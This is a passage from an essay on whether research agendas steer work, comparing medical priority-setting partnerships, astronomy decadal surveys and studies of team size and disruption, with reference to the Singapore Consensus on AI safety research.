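The twelfth priority received about seven times as much as the third. Five of the 23 received nothing, including the sixth, which the children had ranked first. The first priority did very well, but it is broad enough to cover most cancer research. Three-quarters of the 452 studies were laboratory work that had not reached patients. Every study matched at least one priority, so a match is very weak evidence that the list influenced anyone.

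The grants also can't show whether spending changed after the partnership published its priorities, because the partnership was still collecting questions in 2020. A repeated comparison for palliative care comes closer to testing this. Bish and colleagues report that by 2023 some money had gone to the palliative care partnership's top 11 questions, but the top-ranked question was only ninth for direct funding.

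A network of researchers in children's emergency medicine had more success with the list of priorities it published in 2015 after surveying its members. According to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, the network has since addressed most of them through studies at several hospitals. This is the network's own account, and its members may have proposed studies they already wanted to do. Many people contributed to this list too, so the main difference from the cancer partnership may be that the contributors could run the studies themselves.

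### Astronomers rank what agencies will build

About every ten years since the 1960s, the US National Academies has convened astronomers to recommend projects for the coming decade. These decadal surveys collect proposals from across the field, and a committee ranks the large ones. NASA and the National Science Foundation, which help pay for the surveys, use the rankings to plan their budgets.

The highest-ranked space projects have done well. The telescope ranked first in the 2001 survey became the James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 2021 after its cost had grown from an estimated $1 billion to about $10 billion. The telescope ranked first in the 2010 survey is now called the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope. The White House proposed cancelling it in three successive budgets, but Congress kept funding it, and its supporters could cite the ranking. Two projects lower on the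 2010 list, a gravitational-wave detector and an X-ray observatory, stopped being joint American and European missions soon after the survey.

The rankings deserve only part of the credit. A committee had recommended a large infrared telescope in 1996, and NASA was studying one before the 2001 survey, so the ranking probably did more to protect the project than to start it. Astronomers also have unusually strong reasons to accept a common ranking, because many of them need instruments that only a government can afford. In AI safety, by contrast, a student who dislikes the official priorities can often test her own idea on a rented computer.

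The surveys do show that a large convened group can agree on what should wait. Physicists tried something similar in 1972. In Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities*, the chair of their 17-member committee recalls that they tried to settle priorities and levels of support, using criteria such as a subject's value to other sciences. In both fields, choosing among projects was part of the committee's job, so convening people doesn't by itself explain why the Singapore Consensus has no ranking.

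### What research on team size can add

A well-known study seems to favour small teams directly. Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2019. They measured whether later authors cited a work instead of its sources or along with them. For example, if six later papers cite only the work, two cite it with its sources, and two cite only the sources, the work's disruption score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

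Wu and colleagues found that the disruption of papers fell by 70% as teams grew from one member to fifty. Nearly two-thirds of this effect remained when they compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes, so differences between authors explained only part of it.

The finding is now in dispute. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) attributes the small-team advantage in scientific papers largely to how Wu and colleagues measured it. In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defend Wu's earlier result. They reply that the critics' alternative measure misclassifies work that develops existing ideas, and that large teams still produce more such work after allowing for the length of reference lists.

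Even if the original finding holds, it applies only weakly to agendas. Wu and colleagues counted the people who wrote a paper, while most of the hundred people named in the Singapore Consensus commented on a text that a few others drafted. Readers may also cite a convened text without its sources because it summarises them conveniently, which would raise its disruption score even if it changed nobody's plans. And the pattern didn't hold consistently in computing or engineering, where researchers publish mainly at conferences that the data left out.

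Wu and colleagues again found that works with several authors were less disruptive than those with few when they looked at review articles, which are closer to agendas. They also found that small teams with government funding developed existing ideas as much as large teams did. They suggest that reviewers may be cautious, or that teams may feel bound to the proposals they submitted. If so, a small team with a bold problem list could end up doing much more conventional work once it is funded.

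### Ranking matters when it decides spending

| Agenda | Who chose | Ranked | Money | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems | one author | no | none | many solved, some by people with no tie to him |
| Clay problems | a small board | no | a prize after success | one solved in 26 years, then claims from AI companies |
| Children's cancer priorities | patients, families and clinicians | yes | left to each funder | five of 23 without funding |
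| Astronomy surveys | large committees | yes | agency budgets | top space projects mostly protected |

The number of authors explains little of this. The cancer partnership and the astronomy surveys both involved many people and a ranking, but only the astronomers' ranking was closely tied to a budget. Four cases from different fields can't prove that the budget made the difference, especially since telescopes are so expensive, but they are evidence against the idea that ranking alone is enough to steer research.

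Money alone doesn't redirect research either. The Clay prizes pay only after success, so they can't support anyone during the years of work. The grants that followed the Puerto Rico conference paid researchers in advance, but the priorities were so broad that researchers could relabel existing work to fit them. Money seems most likely to redirect research when a funder has to choose between specific projects and uses the agenda to help decide.

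The explanation about winning assent holds only in a weaker form. Convened groups can leave things out, as astronomers do, and the Alliance's partnerships produce short lists. But a group can also keep its list short by making each item very broad, as the first cancer priority shows. If a committee cut the Singapore text to ten headings, it might be no easier to follow.

The idea that lists steer research because their authors follow through on them is well supported. Dehn and the emergency-medicine network are examples from outside AI safety, though it isn't clear in either case what people would have done without the list. The idea that lists steer research by giving researchers a common point to gather on has weaker support, because the most famous problems attracted researchers long before anyone listed them.

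The exact wording of the Clay problems made it clear what would count as a solution, but it gave mathematicians no easy way to begin. The pole-balancing task in the 2016 list offered both a first step and a way to judge the result. A convened group could write problems in that form too, and a funder could pay for the first experiments.
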